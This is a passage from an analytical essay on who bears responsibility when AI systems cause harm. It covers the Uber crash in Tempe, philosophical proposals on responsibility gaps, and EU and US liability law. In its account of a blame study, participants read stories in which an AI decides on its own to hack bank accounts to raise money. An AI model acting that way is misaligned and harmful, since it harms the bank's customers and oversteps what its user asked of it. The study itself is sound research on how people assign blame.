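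Better records might let the hospital explain the death without making anyone more blameworthy, while clearly assigned duties might have prevented it.

### Foreseeing the kind of error

The usual reply to Matthias is that step 1 demands too much foresight. A restaurant that leaves raw chicken in a warm kitchen is negligent even though it cannot predict which customer will fall ill or when. Ordinary negligence requires only that a careful person would have foreseen that kind of harm and taken precautions against it.

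How foreseeable an error is depends on how one describes it. For the system that withheld the drug, an inquiry could choose among at least three descriptions:

| Description of the error | Could the developer foresee it? | What could the developer have done? |
|---|---|---|
| Some causal belief will be false | Yes, almost certainly | Take general precautions, such as a small supervised trial |
| A treatment will look harmful because doctors give it to the sickest patients | Yes | Check the estimated effect of each treatment for this pattern |
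| The system will withhold this drug from this patient | No | Correct the decision |

The middle description is the most useful for an inquiry because it is specific enough for somebody to know what to check. A developer who knew about the pattern and never checked for it was negligent, even though nobody could have identified the drug in advance.

General knowledge of a risk also matters somewhat in deciding who is responsible. The pneumonia team acted on no more than this when it left its neural networks out of the planned trial. A developer who has the same general knowledge but releases a system without a trial, a way to monitor it or a way to switch it off can't excuse the particular error by saying it was unexpected.

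The responsibility gap remains only when a system that had passed every reasonable check makes a kind of error nobody knew about. Medicine already has such cases, such as when a well-tested drug turns out to have a rare side effect, and people mostly regard them as bad luck. Peter Königs makes this point against those who believe in the gap. He thinks they have not said clearly when gaps occur or why they would be so bad.

 

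Two other objections are less convincing on the question of blame. Johannes Himmelreich argues that commanders control whether an autonomous weapon does harm, because they command it. A hospital manager likewise controls whether the scoring system runs. But a manager who approves a well-tested system has the same control as one who approves an untested system, and only the second deserves blame, because only the second was negligent. Daniel Tigard denies that there is a gap, partly because holding people responsible includes demanding answers and changes from them as well as blaming them. His argument helps with the gaps in explanation, but it doesn't show that anybody is culpable.

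Another argument is that many people are responsible for each harm involving AI, because so many contribute to it. This can be as awkward for an inquiry as having no one responsible. If ten teams each skip a minor check, each lapse may be too small to justify much blame, even though together the lapses killed someone.

Matthias has since shifted his emphasis, arguing in a 2023 interview with The Irish Times that the way to close the responsibility gap is to take on the biggest technology companies and wealthy people, who can break rules without facing consequences. This problem differs from the one he described in 2004, because investigators can know who is responsible and still be unable to hold them to account.

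### Whether some gaps are acceptable

John Danaher, of the University of Galway, argues that a responsibility gap can be welcome when people face a tragic choice, in which every option wrongs somebody. A doctor with one intensive-care bed and two patients who need it may be troubled by her decision for years, and others may blame her whichever patient she picks. If a machine makes the choice, no person has to bear the distress or blame.

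Few of the harms in this subject result from tragic choices. A correct belief would have saved the patient who went without the drug, without harming anyone else. A hospital that likes being relieved of blame may also start handing over decisions that are merely difficult.

Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, give two reasons for wanting a person to be responsible. In their example, a company's software ranks a job applicant, April, last, perhaps because she is a Black woman. The first reason is incentives. If Herbert, the personnel manager, can be blamed for rejecting April, he has a reason to check the ranking, but if only the software's developer can be blamed, many companies can use the software carelessly. The second reason is justice towards April. The first reason supports blaming people for carelessness,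 whether or not harm follows, so it gives no reason to blame anyone when everyone was careful.

### The crash in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was testing as a self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. A safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was behind the wheel. Most of the details come from *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

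The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its mind about what she was:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stays where it is |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays where it is |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Continues along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between the two predictions above |
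| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays where it is |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Continues along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stays where it is, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Enters the car's path |

The changes mattered because the software discarded an object's earlier positions whenever it reclassified the object. Herzberg was walking steadily across the road, so a few of those positions would have shown where she was going. Without them, the software usually treated her as stationary. When it kept one classification long enough, it predicted that she would follow the lane, as it usually did for a vehicle or bicycle. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and it did not allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. In the notation used earlier, it was wrong about the effect of do(keep driving) on her.

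The software recognized an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Avoiding the collision would have required braking harder than Uber's 0.71 g limit, although the car could brake at about 0.92 g on that road. Uber had designed the software to hold off braking for one second in such situations, in case the alarm was false or the driver took over, and not to warn the driver during that second. After that, because braking within the limit could no longer prevent the collision, the software was designed only to sound an alert and slow the car gradually. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

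### What Uber decided and what it could foresee

People at Uber made most of the decisions behind this sequence. They left out the possibility of jaywalking, discarded the tracking history and suppressed the braking. They also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking whenever their software was driving. The changing classifications come closest to a belief that nobody programmed, but the NTSB treats such errors as something a developer should expect and guard against. The Tempe crash is therefore mostly not an example of the responsibility gap that Matthias described.

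The hazard was also easy to foresee. Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and safety drivers told the NTSB that they routinely met jaywalking pedestrians. Uber trained its drivers for this hazard with motorized dummies that stepped into the road, but its software could not anticipate jaywalking.

Precautions were also available. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements and found that its own system would have avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed ideal sensors. However, when Thatcham Research, a British research centre, repeated the situation on a test track with a dummy, the standard car either stopped in time or slowed considerably. Uber had switched the system off because its radar and Volvo's used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands.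 After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and worked with Volvo to set priorities. These changes show that the problem could be fixed, but they do not prove that Uber was careless in not fixing it earlier.

Suppose a network had learned the rule about lanes from recordings with few jaywalkers, rather than engineers writing it. Nobody at Uber could then have explained why the software predicted that Herzberg would stay in her lane. But people at Uber would still have known that pedestrians cross that road, and they could have tested the network with a dummy. They would have been at fault for failing to test for a known hazard, whereas in the actual case they were also at fault for the design.

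### The driver in the moral crumple zone

Vasquez looked down towards the bottom of the centre console for about a third of the time the car was moving, and did so 23 times in the last three minutes. The NTSB found that her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. According to LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, her lawyers later said that she was looking at a messaging program for Uber employees on a work phone and that the show was playing on another phone. She had told the NTSB that she was using the car's tablet, but the tablet's records contradict this.

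An attentive driver would probably have prevented the death. Herzberg was in plain view when the car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before the impact, and full braking within 1.9 seconds would have stopped the car before it reached her. That is a short time compared with the 2 to 3 seconds that Exponent allowed for an unexpected hazard at night in the Cruise case. But watching for hazards was Vasquez's job, and even late braking would have made the impact less severe.

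The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and failure to deal with *automation complacency* as contributing factors. Automation complacency is the tendency of people who supervise a machine to pay less attention the more reliably it works. Vasquez had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. About five months before the crash, Uber had removed the second employee from its test cars, which let it put more cars on the road. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, including Cruise, used two employees per car.

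Uber had the means to notice the problem because cameras filmed the drivers, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Even so, Uber caught 18 drivers breaking its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018 and dismissed nine of them. It had no safety division, and its head of operations also served as safety manager without experience in safety management. This arrangement is a good example of what Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call an active responsibility gap.

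Only Vasquez faced criminal consequences. The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to a neighbouring county. In a letter of 4 March 2019, that county's attorney found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company but gave no reasons (Polk, 2019). She recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat "would or should have seen", but did not discuss what Uber should have foreseen. The NTSB did not adopt its report until that November.

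Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer said that with only one employee in the car, "it was not a question of if but when". The prosecutor replied that she had "one job and one job only". Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had settled with Herzberg's family. The company resumed testing in Pittsburgh nine months after the crash.

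The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this pattern a *moral crumple zone*. The person nearest to an automated system takes the blame, which protects the system and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Porter and colleagues describe this as a documented concern in driving, defence and healthcare, wherever a person has to step in when the machine fails.

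The term can suggest that the person did nothing wrong, which isn't true of Vasquez. To judge how well it fits, we can imagine other trained drivers in her seat. Some would have been watching, but Uber's own records and the research on complacency suggest that before long one of them would have looked away at the wrong moment. Replacing Vasquez would have prevented this death, but a second employee, better monitoring or Volvo's brakes would have protected against distraction in any of Uber's drivers. She deserved some blame, but it is hard to justify that nobody at Uber had to answer in criminal court for relying on her.

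The NTSB's wording may have made that result look more natural than it was. The agency does not assign fault, and it determines "probable cause" to help prevent accidents. A reader who takes the probable cause to be the guilty party will conclude that Uber, which the NTSB named as a contributing factor, mattered less.

### Four proposals applied to Tempe

Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several ways to keep people responsible for what AI systems do. Four of these proposals lead to different conclusions about responsibility in the Tempe case, and they differ greatly in what an inquiry would need to know about the causal relationships the system inferred.

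| Proposal | Verdict on Tempe | What the inquiry must know about the system's causal beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful human control | Uber put a car on the road that nobody properly controlled | Whether the system responds to the facts that matter, such as a person in the road |
| Reasons for the human decision-maker | Uber relied on a driver whom its software told nothing useful, though she could have seen the danger herself | The actual reason for each decision, early enough for a person to act on it |
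| Voluntarily taking responsibility | Someone at Uber could have made themselves answerable for the death | Nothing |
| Shares computed from records | The driver and Uber each have a share, and public institutions may have the rest | How the outcome would have changed without each party's contribution |

**Meaningful human control** has two conditions. The *tracking* condition requires the system's behaviour to respond to the reasons that matter to the people responsible for it. The *tracing* condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand what it can do and recognize their own responsibility for it. Uber's car failed the tracking condition because a person crossing the road is a reason to brake, and the software did not respond to it in time. The car arguably failed the tracing condition too, because although Vasquez had learned about the software's limits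 in training, Uber did not adequately recognize that drivers in her position stop watching.

If responsibility requires control, a finding that nobody had control seems to excuse everyone. Supporters can answer that setting up proper control is itself a duty, and that Uber's managers could have done so or kept the cars off the road. For an inferred belief, tracking has the practical advantage that an outsider can test it. The bed lottery on ward 4 is such a test, although a system can pass every test and still fail in conditions that nobody tried.

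Baum and colleagues are less optimistic about fully autonomous systems. They argue that many decisions need a human who is directly responsible, and that this person must have the system's reasons to judge its recommendations. They describe a recommendation that is the best one given the system's information, but terrible once combined with a further fact the human knows. The human can't recognize this without knowing what the system relied on. For example, a doctor who knows that ward 4 has just become a ward for routine cases could overrule the refusal if the system gave the ward as its reason.

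Their requirement suits decisions that leave time to think. It fits the Tempe crash badly, because nobody could have read and weighed an explanation in 5.6 seconds. It does show how little information the driver got from the software, whose only alert came 0.2 seconds before the impact. The more serious problem is that a stated reason may be false, as the experiments on written reasoning show. A doctor who relies on a false reason could be blamed for an error that the explanation hid. Baum and colleagues could reply that only accurate reasons meet the requirement. In that case, many current systems do not meet it, and hospitals should not ask doctors to take responsibility for those systems' recommendations.

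Maximilian Kiener proposed in 2022 that people can close a responsibility gap by choosing to take responsibility. A person can become answerable for a harm by declaring that they are, even after it has happened, just as someone can create an obligation by making a promise. They then owe the victims an explanation and perhaps an apology, but this does not mean accepting punishment. Uber's settlement with Herzberg's family was not obviously such a declaration, because a company can pay to end a dispute without taking responsibility for the harm.

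Voluntarily accepting responsibility is the only one of the four proposals that works when nobody can find out which causal relationships the system had inferred. But the people with the most to answer for have the least reason to volunteer. A hospital or regulator could address this by requiring a named person to accept answerability for a system before it is used, and more people might agree because Kiener's version carries no punishment. The hospital would have to choose someone with the authority to stop the system. Otherwise, it would be choosing someone in advance to take the blame for a system they could not control.

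### Computing each party's share

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, want developers to record throughout a system's life which components and people contributed to each action. An inquiry could then calculate responsibility, starting from each party's causal contribution:

contribution = P(harm | what happened) − P(harm | the same events without that party's part)

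A party's share of responsibility is proportional to its contribution if it could reasonably have foreseen the harm, and zero otherwise. Foreseeability is judged by what a well-informed person in the party's role should have anticipated, so a company can't lower its share by keeping poor records. The shares add up to 1, and any share not assigned to individual parties goes to institutions that could have closed the gap, for instance through certification or monitoring, but didn't.

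In Tempe, Volvo's system would have avoided the collision in 17 of 20 simulations. If we treat the 20 variations as equally likely, Uber's decision to switch it off made a contribution of 1 − 3/20 = 0.85. Suppose that an attentive driver would have reduced the risk by the same amount. Both Uber and Vasquez could have foreseen the harm, so their shares must be equal, but the formula does not determine how large those shares are. They could each bear 50%, leaving nothing for institutions, or 30%, leaving 40% for institutions such as Arizona's transport department, whose oversight the NTSB called insufficient. Because the institutions' share is defined as the remainder, somebody has to decide how large it should be.

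The calculation also treats foresight as either present or absent. A company that had months to consider the risk gets no extra responsibility for that compared with a driver who had agreed to watch the road. Hu and colleagues partly allow for such differences by dividing responsibility into dimensions, such as law, ethics and professional practice, and weighting each one. They acknowledge that people with different values will dispute the weights, but argue that setting them openly beforehand is better than leaving them unstated in a verdict. That seems right, although the resulting figures will look more objective than they are.

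Hu and colleagues trained monitors to predict from the early part of an agent's log whether its task would fail, and the monitors did much better than chance on four benchmarks. When an agent browsing the web soon went back to the homepage, for example, the estimated risk of failure was 86%. This is P(failure | return to homepage), but a contribution depends on P(failure | do(return to homepage)), which the experiments do not yet measure. The return may be a symptom of a task already going wrong, just as getting the drug was a sign that a patient was very sick. Hu and colleagues also suggest replaying events with one party's involvement removed, which would measure the right quantity where an exact replay is possible.

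### How people assign blame in practice

Juries, journalists and members of the public form their own views of who caused a harm, often before an inquiry reports. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, studied these judgements in five experiments with British and American participants. Each participant read a story about the hacking of accounts at a bank, involving an AI and a user, and then rated each party's causal role and blame from 0 to 100. In all but one of the experiments, the AI did the hacking. One experiment varied how much the AI decided for itself:

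| What happened | Causal role: AI | Causal role: user | Blame: AI | Blame: user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user told the AI to hack the bank | 62 | 82 | 47 | 87 |
| The user asked for money and the AI chose to hack the bank | 80 | 51 | 74 | 50 |
| The AI chose both the goal and the method | 78 | 48 | 73 | 49 |

In the bottom row, the user had told the AI only that he had political ambitions and wanted to raise money for a campaign. Participants still blamed him about as much as they blamed the user who had asked the AI for money. Some of that blame may come from people avoiding the ends of a scale, but the result fits Elish's observation that people blame whoever is nearby.

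When Carro and Lagnado had the AI give the order and a person do the hacking, participants rated the person's blame at about 87, compared with 47 for an AI that had carried out the same order from a user. Participants apparently saw the AI as less free to refuse than the person.

Another experiment added the company that had developed the AI. In one version, the company's tests had shown that the system could attack banks, but the company released it anyway. In the other, the company had not run the tests. Participants regarded the company as a major cause in both versions and judged it much the same in each. They evidently do not think a developer can escape responsibility by not knowing the particular risk. This view is close to the negligence reply to Matthias. Adding the company lowered participants' ratings of the user and hardly changed their ratings of the AI.

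Carro and Lagnado found that people still hold humans responsible for what an autonomous system does. They say this runs counter to the responsibility gap, but Matthias claimed that such blame would be unfair, and a survey of whom people blame cannot refute that. The stories in the study also describe deliberate lawbreaking, so they may be a poor guide to how people judge a system that does harm because it inferred a cause incorrectly.

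In their last experiment, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. The user had again only asked for money. His causal rating fell from 51 to 25 and his blame rating from 50 to 28, although he had done the same thing. A company that describes its product as a chain of separate components could therefore make the people around it look less responsible. An inquiry can guard against this by setting out what each person knew, decided and could have prevented before it describes how the software was put together.

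## Proving liability in law

A patient's family may receive no compensation even if an inquiry finds that a developer was careless, because compensation depends on what the family can prove in court. Claimants normally have to prove that the defendant was at fault or supplied a defective product, that they suffered damage, and that the fault or defect caused it. The damage is usually obvious, but the fault or defect and its link to the damage are much harder to prove when a system acted on causal relationships it inferred from data.

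To show fault in the drug case, the family would have to name something a careful developer would have done differently, such as checking whether the system had mistaken the severity of patients' illness for an effect of the drug. They can't argue this until they know what the system inferred, and the developer has most of the evidence. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that AI's complexity can hide the details of any negligence, so that a claimant loses even when it seems the defendant must have made some mistake. The European Commission has warned that very high up-front costs and longer proceedings could stop victims from claiming at all.

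Causation would also be difficult to prove, even with better access to the system. Many courts require a claim to be more likely true than not. In the drug example, the chance that a refusal caused any one of the 50 deaths among untreated severe patients could be as low as 40%. All 50 families could then lose, even though the refusals caused 20 of the deaths.

### The EU's new product liability rules

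The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, usually called the Product Liability Directive, shifts part of the burden of proof to the manufacturer. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. A 1985 directive still governs older products. But if an older AI system changes substantially through an update or its own learning, the European Union treats it as newly marketed from that moment, which presumably brings it under the new rules.

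Under the EU directive, software counts as a product and a company that provides an AI system counts as its manufacturer. The manufacturer is liable without fault if the product is defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect. According to the directive's explanatory recitals, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm the product causes. A developer therefore can't escape liability merely because nobody chose the inference that led to the harm.

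Claimants still have to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but Article 10 requires the court to presume a defect in three situations:

- The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence that it had to disclose.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule that exists to prevent this kind of harm.
- An obvious malfunction caused the harm during ordinary or foreseeable use.

Once the claimant has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the harm if such defects typically cause harm of that kind. A broader presumption applies when technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure. The claimant then has to show only that a defect is likely, or that it is a likely cause of the damage, for the court to presume it. One example the European Union gives is a causal link that a claimant could prove only by explaining "the inner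 workings of an AI system". Manufacturers can rebut any of these presumptions.

### One claim, step by step

Suppose the developer starts selling the drug-scoring system in an EU country in January 2027. A severely ill patient on ward 4 goes without the drug because of the system's refusal, and she dies. Her family sues the developer. They could use this directive against the hospital only if the hospital had built the system for its own use or substantially modified it.

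The family must first make the claim plausible, using the record of the refusal and a statement from an independent doctor that patients as ill as she was usually do better on the drug. Under Article 9, the developer must then disclose relevant evidence, such as the log of her case and its own tests of the drug's estimated effect. The court can order the developer to present this evidence in a form the family can understand, and to compile new documents if necessary. The court must keep disclosure proportionate and can restrict who sees trade secrets.

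If the developer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the system is defective. Even if the developer complies in full, the family's expert may be unable to tell whether the system treated ward 4 as dangerous or as a sign of severe illness. If the court then found proof excessively difficult, the family would need to show only that a defect is likely. A pattern of refusals to patients whom doctors would have treated might be enough. The family would not have to establish what the system had inferred, or whether a false inference or a wrong goal caused the refusals.

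The family is in a weaker position on the causal link. Death is a typical result of withholding an effective drug, so the court would presume that the defect caused it. But the developer could reply that the patient had a 60% chance of dying even with the drug. If the court accepts this rebuttal, the family loses. Article 10 does not define "likely", and the European Union leaves the standard of proof to national law, so courts in different countries could decide the same case differently. The presumptions help a claimant who can't see how the system works much more than one who can't know whether the drug would have saved the patient.

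The developer could also argue that scientific knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect while the system was under its control. This defence should fail here, because the developer is judged against the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, and doctors' tendency to treat the sickest patients most is a well-known source of confounding. The defence might succeed for a previously unknown kind of error. That would leave a responsibility gap in law, although member states can keep existing rules that exclude the defence and add new ones for particular products. The developer might also blame the doctor for accepting the refusal. Under Article 13, a third party's conduct does not reduce what the developer owes the family, though the developer may be able to recover some of the money from others.

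### Harms the directive leaves out

Only people, not companies, can claim compensation under the directive, and only for death, physical or medically recognised psychological injury, or the loss of property or data. It excludes property used only for work and any data used for work. PocketOS could not have used it to claim for its deleted database, both because PocketOS is a company and because the data was used for work.

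Discrimination and purely financial losses do not trigger liability by themselves either. A borrower refused a loan because of a false causal estimate would have to rely on other law, as would a patient who missed a place on a care programme because an algorithm predicted cost instead of need. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) applies the same limit to AI agents, citing JPMorgan, which leaves an agent's losses with the customer. A company that sells an agent under its own brand will be strictly liable for injuries to people, but not for financial losses.

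Some critics doubt that claimants can prove a defect. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) expects it to be difficult to decide what "defect" means for complex, adaptive systems, and *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) argues that a design defect in an AI system may be impossible to identify. The EU's presumptions partly answer this objection, since a claimant may succeed without identifying the defect. But they depend on each judge's view of what is excessively difficult to prove, and no court has yet applied them.

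### The directive that the Commission withdrew

The European Commission proposed a second law in 2022, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have allowed a court to order a defendant to disclose evidence and, if the defendant refused, to presume that the defendant had breached its duty (Kullas and Harta, 2024, *AI Liability*). The proposal also contained a rebuttable presumption of causation.

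The proposed AI Liability Directive would have helped people the Product Liability Directive does not cover, such as a patient harmed because a hospital carelessly used a system on a group it was never designed for. That patient can still sue the hospital under national law, but without the presumptions in that proposal.

The Commission announced the withdrawal in February 2025 and formally withdrew the proposal on 6 October. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, the Commission had concluded that "no foreseeable agreement" was possible between the Parliament and the member states' governments. Stanciuc (2026) connects the decision to the Commission's drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive, in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. The two explanations are compatible, because the deadlock made the proposal easy to drop.

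The European Parliament took up the question again in October 2026, after several incidents with AI agents. Socialist and Green members called for a new liability law. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, already provides a full set of rules. That reply does not address the main complaint, because the Act regulates companies and lets authorities fine them but creates no way for victims to claim compensation.

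*Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) discusses harm that agents cause during testing, before a company sells anything. The Product Liability Directive exempts a manufacturer that proves it neither marketed the product nor put it into service. According to Stanciuc, Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member of the European Parliament, wants a liability law that also covers testing and development.

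### Whether a right to an explanation reveals the cause

A person who knows how a system reached its decision can better judge whether to sue. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people subject to automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this right in February 2025, in a case about an Austrian mobile phone contract worth €10 a month. The operator had refused a customer the contract after the company Dun & Bradstreet assessed her credit automatically. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) notes that her credit score was in fact good.

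*Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's summary of its ruling, states that the company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough. It may be appropriate to tell her how the result would have changed with different data. If the company says the information includes trade secrets, it must give them to a court or regulator, which decides how much the customer may see.

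A *counterfactual explanation* describes how different data would have changed the result. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026) gives the example of telling an applicant that she would have received a loan had she asked for $16,000 less. Like an auditor's test of changing one input, this shows what affects the decision, but not what causal relationships the system has inferred about the world. The hospital could truthfully tell a patient that she would have received the drug had she been on ward 5, whether the system treated ward 4 as dangerous or as a sign of illness.

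Someone challenging a decision needs to know whether the system treated a fact about them as a sign of a problem or as its cause. Suppose a lender's system refuses an applicant because she has moved house three times in two years. If it treats moving as a sign of unstable income, her payslips would be a good answer. If it treats moving as a cause of missed payments, because bills go to old addresses, she should show that she pays automatically. If she is told only that she would have got the loan with one move instead of three, she won't know which evidence to bring.

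The phrase "actually applied" could require more from some companies than from others. A lender that estimates the effect of each credit limit, as Didi's does, could reasonably have to disclose the estimate and the assumption behind it. If the causal model is implicit, the lender may not know what it is and could honestly explain only which data affected the score, so the ruling helps least with the systems that are hardest to investigate.

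Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation from the deployer. As *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) quotes it, the explanation must cover the system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". The decision doesn't have to be fully automated, so the right could apply where a loan officer makes the final choice. But a deployer often knows less than the developer about what the system inferred. The right covers only the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring. Software that recommends drugs would probably count as a medical device, a category in Annex I, so the patient's family could not rely on Article 86.

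### Logging duties that do not apply yet

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically. Smuha, in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*, lists these logs among the duties for high-risk systems, alongside technical documentation. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties, partly because the technical standards that companies need were late:

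| Rule | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Product Liability Directive | Products marketed or put into service after 8 December 2026 |
| Logging for Annex III uses, such as credit scoring | From 2 December 2027 |
| Logging for Annex I products, such as medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |
| Logging for older systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 |

Other systems already in use on the relevant date don't have to comply unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The regulation did not amend the right to an explanation in Article 86, but that right depends on the postponed rules about which systems are high-risk, so it probably has little practical effect before December 2027.

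The delay also weakens the Product Liability Directive. The European Union intends courts to presume a defect when a product lacks logging that the law requires. If a drug-scoring system is sold in January 2027, the AI Act will not require logging for another 19 months. The family could therefore use this presumption only if another safety law required logging. They could still ask for whatever the developer recorded.

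*Acting with AI* (2026) proposes a rule that would not depend on these dates. Courts would treat inadequate, alterable or selectively kept logs as evidence of a design defect, and could shift the burden of proof to the party best able to preserve the record. The rule would give developers a good reason to keep logs, though it would do more to help establish what happened than why.

### California's ban on blaming the AI

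California has removed one possible defence without changing what a claimant must prove. Since 1 January 2026, *Civil Code section 1714.46* has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law is generally called AB 316, after its bill number.

The argument had already failed in Canada. Air Canada told a tribunal that its chatbot, which had promised a customer a discount, was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal held the airline responsible (Schneier, 2026, *AI and Liability*). AB 316 prohibits the argument in California, so claimants there do not have to contest it. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted".

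A developer can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. In the drug case, it could not argue in its defence that the system reached its false conclusion by itself, but it could make much the same argument by saying that no reasonable developer would have foreseen such a conclusion. The family would then need to show that this kind of error was foreseeable, as in the philosophers' debate about responsibility gaps. No court appears to have published a ruling that interprets the law, so it is uncertain how judges will distinguish the two arguments.

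Srinivasan (2026) makes a different criticism, that AB 316 and the AI Act are both written for a simple chain in which one company develops a system, another deploys it and a person uses it. That model fits badly when an agent's behaviour depends on tools and other agents that nobody considered in the original design. Srinivasan wants lawmakers to require systems that trace who contributed to an action, before courts have to improvise.

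### How a jury divided the fault in Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its driver-assistance system, Autopilot, switched on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon and Dillon Angulo were standing beside the SUV. Benavides Leon died and Angulo was injured.

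In August 2025, a federal jury found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), the jury awarded $19.5 million in compensation to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant rather than compensate for a loss. The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026.

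Under the Florida rule, each party pays only for its own share of the loss. The $42.6 million in compensation is Tesla's third of a total of about $129 million, and McGee was responsible for the rest. Under the EU directive, his carelessness would not have reduced Tesla's liability to the victims, which protects them if a driver can't pay. A European court that found the car defective could have ordered Tesla to pay the whole loss, as assessed by that court.

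The case is now before the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists a brief in which business groups argue that the verdict would create a duty to install features that are not standard in cars. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, wants the court to reverse the verdict or limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. That limit would reduce the punitive damages from $200 million to about $128 million. The Washington Legal Foundation's *Benavides v. Telsa, Inc* (2026) summarizes a brief in which the foundation argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment.

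The business groups' objection concerns what Tesla should have built into the car. A jury can decide that without finding out what Autopilot inferred about the road, so such a case is easier to prove than one that depends on a hidden causal inference. The 33% is a judgement about comparative fault, not a measurement of causal contribution, since McGee's inattention and a car that kept going could both have been necessary for the crash.

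### The case for strict liability

Under a fully strict rule, whoever is responsible for a system pays for the harm it causes, whether or not anyone was careless or the product was defective. The family would still have to prove that the refusal caused the death, but the system's reasons would not affect compensation. *Law Proofing the Future* notes that US courts adopted strict liability for defective products in the mid-twentieth century because injured people struggled to prove negligence, and describes strict liability as a viable option for AI.

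Strict liability could also make developers take more care. Suppose a system causes ten deaths a year, with compensation of €1 million for each, and the developer could prevent half of them by spending €2 million a year to find and correct false causal beliefs. If only one family in ten can prove negligence, the developer expects to pay €1 million a year, and the corrections would save it just €500,000. If every family recovers compensation under strict liability, they would save it €5 million, more than they cost. Lawfare makes a related argument, that developers are usually best placed to reduce the risk through their choice of training data and safeguards, and can spread the cost through their prices.

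One objection is that compensation without an inquiry may leave the cause unknown. If the family can win without proving what the system inferred, their lawyers have little reason to pay an expert to find out. The developer might settle quickly, and other hospitals would not learn about a false inference that their own systems may also make. The developer has a financial reason to investigate only if correcting the problem costs less than continuing to pay compensation. In the example, it would not investigate if the corrections cost €6 million a year.

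Ramakrishnan, in the Yale Journal on Regulation, argues that the threat of lawsuits discourages frontier AI developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, although society relies on them to do so. This effect seems strongest where liability depends on fault, because an internal report identifying a risk can prove that the developer knew about it. Under strict liability, the developer owes compensation whether it knew or not, though such a report could still expose it to punitive damages. Ramakrishnan wants regulation in advance, with a government body or neutral experts empowered to check that developers investigate properly. This would give developers an incentive to find the causes of harm, which having to pay compensation may not do on its own.

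Insurance is the other main concern. Hospitals can insure against ordinary medical mistakes because these are mostly independent. If 200 hospitals use the same version of a system, one false causal inference can harm patients in all of them at once, so an insurer may charge a high premium or refuse to cover the risk. Fault-based rules also complicate insurance. The European Commission found that companies can't easily predict how courts will apply these rules to AI. The Product Liability Directive requires the Commission to report by December 2030 on whether insurance is available.

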